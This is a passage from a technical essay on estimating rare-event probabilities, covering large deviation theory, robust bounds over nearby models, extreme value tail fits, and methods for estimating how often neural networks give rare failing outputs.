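$$\mathbb{P}(S_n\ge s)=n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar F\big(\max(M_{n-1},\,s-S_{n-1})\big)\big],$$

where $\bar F(x)=\mathbb{P}(X>x)$ and $M_{n-1}$ is the largest of the first $n-1$ terms. One draws those terms from their ordinary distribution and computes the chance of the final jump from its formula. No draw has to produce the rare event.

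Heavy-tailed kicks also change how a system escapes from a valley. The ball in a double well crosses the barrier through one large kick rather than a gradual climb. The mean waiting time grows as a power of one over the noise strength, and it depends more on the width of the well than on the height of the barrier.

### Why the exponent multiplies model errors

Suppose the tails are light and $P\approx Ce^{-E}$, where $E$ is the whole exponent. If a one per cent change in some parameter changes $E$ by $s$ per cent, a small relative error $h$ in that parameter multiplies the probability by about $e^{-sEh}$. Since $E$ is larger for rarer events, the same relative error in the rate function changes their estimated probability by a larger factor.

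For a Gaussian, $E=z^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and $s=-2$. At six standard deviations $E=18$, so a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed should raise the probability by a factor of $e^{3.6}$, or 37. The exact factor is 25, because the estimate is accurate only for very small changes. A standard deviation 10% smaller lowers the probability by a factor of 75. At $E=100$, a standard deviation 10% larger raises the probability by a factor of about 40 million.

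Estimating the probability of a six-standard-deviation event within a factor of two requires knowing $\sigma$ within 1.9%. About 1,350 independent observations give a standard error that small if the distribution is Gaussian. If it isn't, more observations make the estimate of $\sigma$ more precise but don't correct the error from assuming a Gaussian tail.

Most models have many parameters, and repeating the search for each would be slow. Let $a$ be a parameter that affects both the rate function of the inputs and the observable $F$. At the most likely point,

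$$\frac{dI}{da}=\partial_a I-\nu\,\partial_a F,$$

with $\nu$ the multiplier from the search. The most likely point itself moves when $a$ changes, but at a smooth constrained minimum this movement has no first-order effect on $I$. One solution of the adjoint equation therefore gives the sensitivity to every parameter.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, work with the exact probability. Let $p_a$ be the density of the random inputs. Differentiating the integral of $p_a$ over the event $A$ and dividing by $P$ gives

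$$\frac{d\ln P}{da}=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_a\ln p_a\,\big|\,A\big].$$

The quantity inside the average is the score. Weighted draws from importance sampling already represent the system's distribution conditional on the event, so averaging the score over them takes almost no extra computation. In the six-sigma example, the average score with respect to the logarithm of $\sigma$ is 37, which is $2E=36$ plus 1 from the prefactor.

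They also bound the sensitivity without any rare-event sampling. If $H$ is the cumulant generating function of the score, then for every event with probability at least $e^{-M}$,

$$\frac{d\ln P}{da}\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\frac{H(\alpha)+M}{\alpha},$$

with a matching lower bound. For the mean of a unit Gaussian, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2M}$. At six standard deviations this gives 6.4, and the true sensitivity is 6.2. The Cramér–Rao inequality, the usual tool for ordinary averages, gives 32,000, because it grows like $1/\sqrt P$. A small value of the bound clears a parameter for all such events at once, so nobody needs to study that parameter further.

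When a parameter is uncertain, using only the best guess usually understates the risk. If standard deviations of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are equally plausible, the average probability of exceeding 6 is $8.5\times10^{-9}$, nearly nine times the value at 1.0. The largest standard deviation accounts for 96% of that average, so reporting all three probabilities is more informative than reporting the average alone. More data may not remove the uncertainty. Farazmand and Sapsis point out that modellers tune parameters to match observations, which works poorly for extremes because few have been observed.

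### Bounds over all nearby models

Varying the parameters tests only for errors that the model's formula can represent. A broader check is to compute the event's largest probability over all distributions $Q$ close to the nominal distribution $P$, whatever their shape. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy, the average of $\ln(dQ/dP)$ under $Q$.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, give the solution. The worst alternative multiplies the density by one constant inside the event and by another outside it. If the nominal probability is $p$ and the allowed relative entropy is $\delta$, the worst-case probability $q$ solves

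$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\delta.$$

A Gaussian with a 10% larger standard deviation has relative entropy 0.0097 with respect to the nominal one. Setting $\delta$ to that value allows just enough room for the error discussed above, and the bound can be compared with what that error does:

| Threshold | Nominal Gaussian | Standard deviation 10% larger | Worst case with $\delta=0.0097$ |
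|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| 4 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | $2.8\times10^{-3}$ |
| 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ | $7.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | $7.6\times10^{-24}$ | $4.9\times10^{-20}$ | $2.2\times10^{-4}$ |

The bound is useful at a threshold of 2, but between thresholds of 6 and 10 the nominal probability falls by 14 orders of magnitude while the bound falls by less than a factor of four. For small $p$, moving probability $q$ into the event adds only about $q\ln(q/p)$ to the relative entropy, so $q$ can be roughly $\delta/\ln(1/p)$. The bound therefore depends on the logarithm of $p$ and falls slowly as the event becomes rarer.

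This looseness arises because the measure of closeness allows systems like the worst case at 6, which follows the nominal model except for a hidden fault that occurs once in 1,300 runs and always causes the event. A few hundred clean runs cannot exclude such a fault. Anyone with good reason to rule it out needs a measure of closeness that also excludes it.

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, use such a measure. For an order $\alpha>1$, the Rényi divergence is

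$$R_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)^\alpha\Big].$$

It averages a power of the density ratio instead of its logarithm, which heavily penalises probability placed where the nominal model has almost none. At order 2, the 10% wider Gaussian has divergence 0.011 and the hidden fault 3.2, although their relative entropies are equal. For every event $A$, Atar and colleagues prove that

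$$Q(A)\le P(A)^{1-1/\alpha}\,e^{(\alpha-1)R_\alpha(Q\|P)}.$$

The exponent now shrinks by a fixed fraction, where the relative-entropy bound replaced it with a logarithm. For the wider Gaussian at a threshold of 6, the best order is about 5.65. The bound is then $5.0\times10^{-8}$, twice the true probability. (Above order 5.76 the divergence is infinite, so the choice of order matters.)

Their worked example bounds the probability that a Brownian motion with an unknown drift of size at most 0.1 exceeds 4 within one time unit. Without drift, the probability is $6.3\times10^{-5}$. With the orders that give the tightest bounds, the inequality and its lower counterpart place the probability between $4.1\times10^{-5}$ and $9.8\times10^{-5}$. These bounds are close to the best possible, since the exact values for constant drifts of $-0.1$ and $0.1$ are $4.2\times10^{-5}$ and $9.4\times10^{-5}$.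 The bounds also hold for drifts that change with position.

This requires an assumption about the tail. Blanchet and Murthy show that around a light-tailed extreme value distribution, a relative-entropy neighbourhood of any radius contains distributions whose tails fall roughly like $1/x$. Rényi neighbourhoods of order above 1 contain only light tails in that case. Birghila and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. They find that the worst-case tail of a heavy-tailed reference decays at a rate that depends only on how distance is measured, whatever the reference's own tail index. The choice of closeness measure therefore largely determines the tail, and it matters more than the choice of radius $\delta$.

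### Smoothness and chaos

Searches for the most likely cause of an extreme event follow gradients, so they need an observable without jumps. A quick test is to compare the adjoint gradient with finite differences of several sizes in a few random directions. If they disagree at every size, the reason is probably a programming error or a switch in the model, such as a valve that opens or a wave that breaks. Replacing the switch with a smooth approximation can help if the answer converges as the approximation gets sharper. If it doesn't, splitting is an alternative that doesn't need gradients.

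The excursion method of Rao and Anitescu also requires the linearised equations to be bounded. Chaotic systems violate this over long times because their gradients keep growing.

Large gradients slow the optimiser, but the worse problem is that its answer no longer indicates how likely the event is. In a simple example, the system doubles a standard normal starting value 20 times and keeps only the fractional part. The event, a result above 0.999, has probability 0.001. The starting values that cause it form about a million narrow intervals per unit of length. One of these intervals ends at zero, the most likely starting value, so the smallest rate over the event is zero and the large deviation estimate is 1. The optimiser has found a valid way for the event to happen, but the event is rare because the intervals are narrow, and the rate function does not account for their width.

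In a real model, this shows up as an exponent that keeps falling as the duration grows, and restarts that find unrelated causes at nearly the same rate. One can shorten the duration until the exponent settles and draw the initial state for the shorter window from an ordinary long simulation. If the event takes longer than that to develop, the remaining options are splitting and cloning, as in the heatwave studies. Chaos over long times doesn't rule out using large deviation theory for time averages, because that theory relies on the system losing memory of its earlier states.

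### Instabilities as a separate route

Some systems produce extremes without noise or any unusual push from outside. Farazmand and Sapsis describe systems with a slow and a fast time scale, in which the state drifts along a surface that attracts nearby states in some places and repels them in others. When the state reaches a repelling part, it leaves the surface in a burst and then returns. The geometry of the surface determines the size of the burst.

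Mohamad, Cousins and Sapsis (2015), in *A probabilistic decomposition-synthesis method for the quantification of rare events*, explain that small-noise theory is poorly suited to these extremes because it measures the probability of straying from a noise-free solution. The extremes arise instead from the system's ordinary irregular motion whenever it enters an unstable region. The theory of transitions between stable states does not fit either, because the system makes a temporary excursion rather than moving to a second state. The size of the excursion depends on how strong the instability is and how long it lasts.

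They therefore split the distribution of the observable $q$:

$$\rho(q)=\rho(q\mid\text{unstable episode})\,P_r+\rho(q\mid\text{background})\,(1-P_r).$$

Here $P_r$ is the share of time or space that unstable episodes occupy. The calculation has four parts:

1. Build a small model of the few components that grow during an instability, and compute the distribution of $q$ within an episode.
2. Use the small model to find which background states trigger an episode.
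3. Estimate the background distribution, often well approximated by a Gaussian, as if the instabilities did not exist.
4. Compute how often the background enters the triggering region, which gives $P_r$.

Suppose a system's background follows a unit Gaussian, but the system spends one part in 10,000 of its time in episodes during which the standard deviation is 5. The probability of exceeding 6 is then $1.2\times10^{-5}$, almost entirely because of the episodes. A Gaussian fitted to the background underestimates this probability by a factor of about 12,000. Most records of a thousand observations contain no episode.

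Mohamad and colleagues tested the method against plain Monte Carlo on a pair of coupled oscillators and an equation for water waves, and reported accurate tails beyond ten standard deviations. The split between episodes and background assumes that the episodes barely affect the background statistics, that they are independent of one another, and that a few components describe them. An episode that leaves the whole system more energetic would violate the first assumption, and clustered episodes would violate the second.

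The optimiser can still work when the system has an instability. It worked for the nonlinear focusing of waves because the randomness was in the initial state of the sea and the waves grew quickly. The separate treatment is for cases where the state that triggers the instability arises from long chaotic motion.

### Fitting a generalised Pareto tail

If nobody has trustworthy equations, the tail has to come from data. The basis is a limit theorem for the excess over a high threshold $u$. Whenever suitably rescaled maxima of independent draws converge to a limiting distribution, the excess over $u$ approaches the generalised Pareto distribution as $u$ rises, so that

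$$\mathbb{P}(X>x)\approx\mathbb{P}(X>u)\Big(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the scale of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ largely determines how the far tail behaves. A positive $\xi$ gives a power law with exponent $1/\xi$, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail with a finite upper limit.

In practice one picks the lowest threshold above which the mean excess plot is straight, counts the exceedances to get $\mathbb{P}(X>u)$, and fits $\xi$ and $\sigma$ by maximum likelihood. For the Danish claims, Birghila and colleagues take $u=9.97$ million, the 95% quantile, which leaves about 108 claims. They obtain $\sigma=7.03$ and $\xi=0.49$. Their settings imply a 95% interval for $\xi$ of roughly 0.23 to 0.76, and the width of that interval grows into something much larger as one extrapolates:

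| Size of claim | Probability with $\xi=0.23$ | With $\xi=0.49$ | With $\xi=0.76$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | $8.8\times10^{-4}$ | $2.2\times10^{-3}$ |
| 1,000 million | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ | $8.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |

At 100 million the range covers a factor of 17, and at 1,000 million a factor of nearly 10,000. (The table holds $\sigma$ fixed, which exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a sample that suggests a larger shape tends to suggest a smaller scale.)

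Even a modest extrapolation leaves wide uncertainty. From 48 years of rainfall at a site in south-west England, Blanchet and Murthy estimate the daily total exceeded about once in 100 years. An extreme value distribution fitted to the yearly maxima gives $98.6\pm17.7$ mm. A published generalised Pareto fit to the large exceedances, which they use for comparison, gives $106.3\pm40.7$ mm. Taking the worst case over a Rényi neighbourhood of order 2 around the first fit raises the level to 132 mm.

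Those margins cover only sampling error. The fit also assumes that the observations are independent or at least thinned into separate events, that conditions did not change during the record, and that the threshold is high enough for the limit theorem. Blanchet and Murthy quote the statistician Stuart Coles, who says that the assumptions behind the extrapolation cannot be verified and that the usual intervals are lower bounds on the real uncertainty. They illustrate this with 2,000 draws from a power law, adding 50 to every value above 5 so that nothing falls between 5 and 55. For most choices of block size, the 95% interval for the level exceeded once in 1,000 draws lies far below the true level. Fits to threshold exceedances are also unstable, even though about a sixth of the draws lie beyond the gap.

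### Data or model

Six standard deviations again make a convenient test. Suppose one analyst assumes a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation. Another assumes nothing about the centre and uses a generalised Pareto tail that matches the true density and its slope at the 95% quantile. With unlimited data, they would report the following:

| | Data really Gaussian | Data really Student t, five degrees of freedom |
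|---|---|---|
| True probability | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| Gaussian model | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ |
| Generalised Pareto tail | 0 | $9\times10^{-5}$ |

For Gaussian data the matched shape parameter is $-0.20$, which puts an upper limit on the observable at 4.04 standard deviations. The limiting value is zero, but a Gaussian approaches it so slowly that a threshold at the 95% quantile is far too low for the limit to apply. For the t distribution, the same method underestimates the probability by a factor of three, while the Gaussian model underestimates it by a factor of 290,000.

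When the model is right, its advantage over the Pareto fit is larger with limited data. With 1,000 Gaussian observations, sampling error in the standard deviation typically changes the model's probability estimate by a factor of 2.3. The Pareto fit uses 50 exceedances and has a standard error of about 0.11 in the shape parameter, so its 95% interval for the probability runs from zero to roughly $10^{-5}$.

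The model-based estimate is therefore much better if its form is right, but the data cannot confirm that form far beyond the record. Known equations justify more confidence than a distribution chosen for convenience, because experiments on ordinary behaviour can test them. The Pareto fit is safer for extrapolating to a few times the length of the record, since it reflects heavy tails and omitted mechanisms that have already affected the recorded data.

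If both a model and an observed record are available, tail fits can be used to test the model. One simulates many records of the same length as the real one, fits a generalised Pareto tail to each at the same threshold, and checks whether the shape and scale from the real record fall within the simulated spread. A threshold that is too low causes the same error in every fit, so the error largely cancels in the comparison. If the real values fall outside the spread, this suggests that the model is wrong or that conditions have changed. With 50 exceedances, though, the test cannot distinguish a shape of 0 from one of 0.1.

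## Neural networks with a known input distribution

A trained neural network with fixed weights is a known function that turns an input into a number, much as the equations of the elastic rod turned 30 random softnesses into an extension. Computing its gradient takes little more computation than running it. If the inputs follow a stated distribution, the probability that the output passes a threshold is a tail probability like those in the earlier sections. Because the network is itself the system under study, errors in the equations are no longer a concern, and the input distribution is the only remaining assumption.

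When a network approximates a system whose equations are unknown or take too long to solve, even an exact calculation gives only the probability that the network produces the event. The real system may produce it far more or far less often.

### The most likely failing input

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and we want to know how often random noise in the pixels changes the label. With independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel, the most likely failure is the nearest image that gets a different label, which machine learning researchers call an adversarial example. Its distance from the original image determines the exponent of the failure probability. For an image of 784 pixels, noise with standard deviation 0.1 and a nearest failure at distance 0.6, the failure is six standard deviations away. If the boundary there is flat, noise causes it about once in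 a billion images. The noise typically has length $0.1\sqrt{784}=2.8$, nearly five times the distance to the failure, but it rarely points close enough to the direction of the failure to cross the boundary. A network can therefore withstand random noise well and still have adversarial examples close by.

Gradient descent can find a failing input, but it may stop at a local minimum and report too large an exponent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, avoid this by using integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables can take only whole values. They consider Gaussian inputs and predictors that are piecewise linear. That class includes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $y=\max(0,s)$ for an input $s$. If $s$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, a variable $b$ that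 is either 0 or 1 turns the unit into linear constraints:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge s,\qquad y\le ub,\qquad y\le s-l(1-b).$$

These constraints force $y=s$ when $b=1$ and $y=0$ when $b=0$. The whole network becomes a list of such constraints, and a solver that runs to completion returns the nearest failing input with a proof that no other failing input is nearer.

One point may not be enough, since failures can lie in several directions. The full procedure below assumes the inputs have been rescaled to be standard normal.

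1. Find the failing input closest to the origin.
2. Draw the plane through it, perpendicular to the line from the origin, and exclude everything beyond that plane from the search.
3. Find the closest failing input among those that remain, and exclude its half-space too.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no failing input is left.
5. Sample from a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point found, and weight the draws as usual.

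The sampling step works because the weights of failing inputs are bounded. Take a mixture of $m$ Gaussians with equal shares, and let $x$ be a failing input in the half-space that belongs to the point $a$. The weight of $x$ is at most $m\,e^{-a\cdot x+|a|^2/2}$, and because $a\cdot x\ge|a|^2$ in that half-space, this is at most $m\,e^{-|a|^2/2}$. With ten points at distance 6 or more and a true probability of $10^{-9}$, the relative variance of one draw is at most about 150, so 15,000 draws give an error of 10% or less, while plain Monte Carlo needs $10^{11}$ draws for the same accuracy. Bai and colleagues prove that their scheme is asymptotically efficient in the sense used earlier.

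The bound on the weights depends on finding every point. Missing one causes the same error as missing a route in the earlier two-sided example, so stopping the search early is risky. With 784 inputs, knowing that the remaining failures are all at least 6 from the origin helps little, because nearly all random inputs are at least that far away.

Integer programming also works for random forests, which Bai and colleagues encode in the same way as networks. Gradient descent does not, because a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its output is constant between jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The drawback of integer programming is computing time. Each unit whose sign the bounds do not settle adds a yes-or-no variable, which doubles the number of combinations. Solvers discard most combinations early, but they are not guaranteed to finish in a practical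 time on a large network.

### Splitting when only the scores are visible

Splitting needs neither gradients nor access to the network's internal structure. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random perturbations change a classifier's prediction. The natural score for splitting is the margin, which is the network's highest output among the wrong labels minus its output for the right label, and the event occurs once the margin reaches zero.

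An image has no time direction, so a copy cannot restart from the moment it crossed a level. One moves it at random instead. For standard normal inputs, a suitable move from $x$ is

$$x'=\sqrt{1-s^2}\,x+s\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise and $s$ sets the size of the step. This move preserves the normal distribution. Accepting $x'$ only if its margin exceeds the current level, and otherwise staying at $x$, then samples the inputs above that level. The earlier example, with 1,000 copies and a probability of $10^{-9}$, needed about 20,700 replacements. At 20 moves each, the network runs about 414,000 times, which is practical for most image classifiers.

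If 20 moves are too few to separate a copy from its parent, the error is larger than in the idealised case. Small steps leave the copies clustered, while large steps mostly land below the level and are rejected. The copies can also all end up near inputs that receive one wrong label, even when another wrong label is easier to reach from elsewhere in the input space. If the network has no failing inputs within reach, the levels rise slowly without reaching zero, and the running product of conditional probabilities only suggests how small the failure probability must be. Integer programming can prove that there are no failures within a given distance, but splitting can handle networks far too large for such a proof.

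### Error exponents for repeated observations

A different kind of exponent arises when a classifier sees many observations before it decides. Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning*, study a network that must choose between two classes, such as "no ship" and "ship". For each observation $x_i$, let $t(x_i)$ be the logarithm of the network's probability for class 1 minus that for class 0. In the simplest case, the decision statistic is the average

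$$T_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t(x_i),$$

and the classifier chooses class 1 if $T_n\ge\gamma$. Once training is over, the function $t$ is fixed, so $T_n$ is an ordinary average and the Gärtner–Ellis theorem applies. Both error probabilities fall exponentially in $n$ under these conditions:

1. The weights stay fixed, and all $n$ observations come from the same class.
2. For each class, the scaled cumulant generating function $\lambda(k)$ of $T_n$ has a finite, differentiable limit. Independent observations of a bounded score satisfy this automatically.
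3. The threshold $\gamma$ lies strictly between the average scores of the two classes.

The probability of wrongly choosing class 1 is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{k_\gamma\sqrt{2\pi n\,\lambda''(k_\gamma)}}\;e^{-nI(\gamma)},\qquad \lambda'(k_\gamma)=\gamma,$$

with $\lambda$ and $I$ computed for class 0. The other error has the same form. For a Gaussian score this prefactor is the familiar $1/(z\sqrt{2\pi})$, with $z$ the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The practical attraction is that $\lambda$ needs only a sample of scores from each class. One can therefore measure the classifier on single observations and predict its error on sequences of ten or a hundred.

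For independent observations from two known distributions, the best possible statistic, which serves as a benchmark, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. If the probability of a false alarm (choosing class 1 when class 0 is true) is held fixed, the best exponent for the probability of a miss is the relative entropy of the class 0 distribution with respect to the class 1 distribution.

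Braca and colleagues compared a small network with this benchmark on two classes centred 0.05 apart, with Laplace noise, which has exponential tails on both sides. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 observations brought the network's exponents closer to the best possible ones. In a similar Gaussian problem, 1,000 training observations per hypothesis were enough for the network to match the optimal test.

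They then moved the centres 2 apart and compared the large deviation formula with the normal approximation in a million simulations. The normal approximation worked with fewer than about ten observations. Beyond that, its predicted miss probability fell too fast, while the large deviation formula continued to follow the simulations. For the optimal statistic, the true exponent is 1.14 per observation, but the normal approximation gives 1.58, so after ten observations its estimate is too low by a factor of about 90, ignoring prefactors.

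### Radar images and handwritten digits

In their largest test, Braca and colleagues trained a convolutional network to decide whether a simulated image of 500 by 500 pixels contained a target. Each pixel was either on or off, and the probability of being on was 0.9 inside a target and 0.1 in the background. The training set contained 51,200 images with elliptical or rectangular targets and 25,600 without a target. The large parameter $n$ is the number of pixels the target covers, not the number of images. The network's output is no longer a sum of independent terms, and nobody has proved that the limit of the cumulant generating function exists in this case, so the evidence is numerical.

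In $10^5$ simulations with a circular target, the probability of a miss followed the normal approximation for small targets and came closer to the large deviation formula as the target grew. When pixels were on with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which differed from those used in training, the network missed more targets but still missed fewer as the target grew. The false alarm probability has no exponent in $n$, because an image without a target does not depend on target size. The normal approximation gave a reasonable threshold for moderate false alarm rates but was less accurate for rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$.

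The real radar data provide much weaker support. They come from a harbour radar in the Gulf of La Spezia and show three vessels, which cover 788, 446 and 250 pixels. The images contained so few false detections that Braca and colleagues added artificial ones, at the rate used in the simulations, and generated 1,000 versions of each scene. The network detected the vessels although it had been trained only on simulated targets, and the histograms of its scores looked Gaussian. The histograms confirm the shape of the distribution near its centre, but 1,000 versions per scene are too few to confirm an exponent for errors much rarer than one in a thousand.

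A shorter paper by the same group, *Large Deviations for Classification Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Braca, Millefiori and colleagues, 2023), uses images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000. A network with a single hidden layer of eight units classified sequences of $n$ images as showing only zeros or only other digits. Both approximations were close to the measured error rates, and the large deviation formula was closer. Longer training raised the exponents on average.

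The measured error rates do not extend far into the tail. The collection has 6,903 images of zeros, so Braca and colleagues could measure an error probability of about $10^{-3}$ for zeros only at $n=1$, where it corresponds to about seven misread images. At $n=10$, the zeros form only 690 separate sequences. The predicted curves continue to much smaller probabilities. However, the tilt that makes the average score equal to the threshold has to give substantial weight to the few images with scores at or beyond the threshold, so those images largely determine the predicted exponent for longer sequences.

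The first condition raises a larger difficulty. In the digit test, every image in a sequence is a new random draw, usually by another writer, but twenty pictures of one pedestrian are not twenty independent draws from the population of pedestrians. Suppose the error exponent is 1 per image, but one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something that the network misreads every time. After twenty images, the formula gives an error of around $e^{-20}$, or $2\times10^{-9}$. The true error cannot fall below $10^{-4}$, however many pictures the camera takes of the same pedestrian. This is the mixture problem from the discussion of kinks, with the kind of pedestrian drawn only once. The exponent describes how quickly repeated observation removes random errors and doesn't account for how often the network meets an object that it always misreads.

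### Following a distribution through the layers

All the methods so far run the network on chosen or random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, instead start from the input distribution and compute how each layer changes it. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that wants such estimates to train networks to avoid rare, very harmful outputs. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternately multiply by a weight matrix and apply a simple nonlinear function to every unit. The inputs are standard normal.

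The distribution of the activations in a wide layer is too complicated to store in full. The method, called cumulant propagation, keeps only its low-order cumulants, which are the coefficients in the power series of the cumulant generating function:

$$\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]=\kappa_1k+\frac{\kappa_2}{2!}k^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{3!}k^3+\dots$$

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third and higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one. With many units there are also joint cumulants, such as covariances. The calculation has four steps.

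1. Choose the highest order $K$ to keep. Start with the input's cumulants: a mean of zero, the identity matrix as covariance, and zero for everything higher.
2. At a weight matrix $W$, transform the cumulants exactly. The mean $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, the covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$, and higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. At a nonlinear function, expand it in Hermite polynomials, which are polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and compute the new cumulants from the old ones and the expansion's coefficients.
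4. Repeat to the last layer and read off the mean of the output.

For a single ReLU with a Gaussian input of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the third step gives a mean output of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of $\sigma^2/2$. In these networks $\sigma^2$ is about 2 in the first layer, so a unit's output has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The result is exact with one hidden layer, but further layers introduce error because their inputs are sums of ReLU outputs and so only approximately Gaussian.

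In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is small, of order one over the square root of the width, so truncating the expansion causes little error. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the same truncation would leave an error that doesn't vanish as the width grows. Wu and colleagues therefore treat terms with repeated units separately, and for odd $K$ they also track one extra number, a sum over cumulants of the next order. Without these two corrections, the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

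### Where it beats sampling

For a network of fixed depth and width $n$, the mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling when the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments use ReLUs and two other common functions. At width 256, the results depend strongly on depth:

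| Hidden layers | Efficiency against plain Monte Carlo, counted in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Better at low orders, worse once $K=4$ |

The advantage is generally smaller when measured by running time, though it remains for networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the reduction to inefficient code. Keeping more cumulants can make the estimate worse in narrow or deep networks.

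One test of cumulant propagation on rare events used networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last activation function with one that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a tail probability. With $K=3$, cumulant propagation used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. That many runs could not reliably detect a probability below about $2\times10^{-4}$, but cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller. Plain Monte Carlo would need over six million runs for that accuracy, about 1,100 times the computation. The error is an average over networks with similar probabilities, so it is not an error bar for any one of them.

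The advantage disappears at probabilities of about $2\times10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit, where no method tested did much better than estimating zero. A few cumulants describe the cumulant generating function near $k=0$, but rare events depend on it at larger $k$. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the first three cumulants give the function to within 4% at $k=0.5$, the tilt that makes a value of 2 typical. At $k=0.9$, where 10 is typical, they give 1.55 instead of 2.30.

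Fitting a Gaussian to sampled outputs and extrapolating did worse than cumulant propagation, mostly because a Gaussian's third cumulant is zero. Estimating the first three cumulants from samples and extrapolating did better than the Gaussian fit but worse than computing the cumulants from the weights.

The more serious limit is that the weights in these experiments are random and independent. Training gives weights a structure that the error analysis does not cover, and people who want to know a failure probability usually have a trained network. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training. For future work, they suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and they expect to need the history of training to find the structure. For now, the result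 proves that sampling is not always the best way to estimate a network's rare outputs, but we can conclude little from it about any network in use.

### Random weights are a separate question

Many papers on large deviations in neural networks concern random weights rather than random inputs. In *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026) fix a finite set of inputs and draw the weights of a convolutional network from a Gaussian distribution. As the number of channels (the parallel sets of features in a layer) grows, the covariances between the network's outputs converge to fixed values, and the outputs approach a Gaussian distribution. Bassetti et al. prove that the probability of covariances far from those values decays exponentially in the number of channels. Earlier papers proved similar results for fully connected networks.

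A second theorem applies when the distribution over weights has been updated on a finite set of observations, as in Bayesian statistics. It comes closer to describing a trained network but still describes a population of networks. The difference matters even for a toy network with output $wx$. If training has fixed $w=2$ and inputs are standard normal, the output exceeds 5 with probability 0.006. If instead the input is fixed at $x=1$ and $w$ is standard normal, the probability is $3\times10^{-7}$. The first probability is the failure rate of one network, while the second is the fraction of random networks that would fail on one input and has no direct bearing on how often a particular trained network fails. Wu and colleagues also draw random weights, but their algorithm holds each network's weights fixed and averages only over inputs.

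### A network in place of a slow function

The simplest kind of surrogate network replaces a known function that is slow to compute. In *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, Junike and Oesting (2025) trained a network on 100,000 examples to price American put options, which give the right to sell a stock at a fixed price until a set date. They could still run the slow calculation, so they measured the network's error directly and fitted a generalised Pareto tail to the largest errors. The error of a continuous network on a bounded set of inputs has a finite maximum, so they designed an estimator that never gives a shape parameter above zero.

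A fit to one test set of 100,000 contracts gave an estimate that the network misprices 0.26% of contracts by more than a third of a cent. The true figure was 0.25%. The fit was reliable for errors that affect at least 0.01% of contracts, but not for rarer ones. A test set of this size contains about ten errors at the 0.01% level, so the fit was accurate only where the data still had a few examples, even though the function was smooth and the draws were independent.

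For a rare event, a network's error near the boundary of the event matters more than its average error over typical inputs. Bai and colleagues describe one approach to driving safety in which a network is trained on simulated scenarios to separate crashes from safe outcomes, and the probability of its crash region is then computed. If the true boundary is six standard deviations away and the learned one is at 5.9, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.8. At 5.5 the factor is 19. Both networks might still classify every scenario in an ordinary test set correctly. Such an overestimate is an upper bound if the learned region contains the whole true region. It is safer to use the learned region only to propose scenarios for the real simulator, as long as the proposals reach every important part of the true region.

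### A network in place of the dynamics

A network that has learned the step from one state to the next makes errors at every step, and a small average forecast error is weak evidence that it can estimate the probability of long, rare spells. In the earlier process with memory, each value was 0.8 times the last plus a Gaussian kick, and the exponent for a 1,000-step average of at least 1 was 20. If a model learns the factor from a record of 1,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.02. With a factor of 0.82, the mean squared error of the one-step forecast rises by only 0.1%, but the exponent falls to 16.2 and the estimated probability is 45 times too high. With 0.78, the exponent is 24.2 and the estimated probability is 67 times too low.

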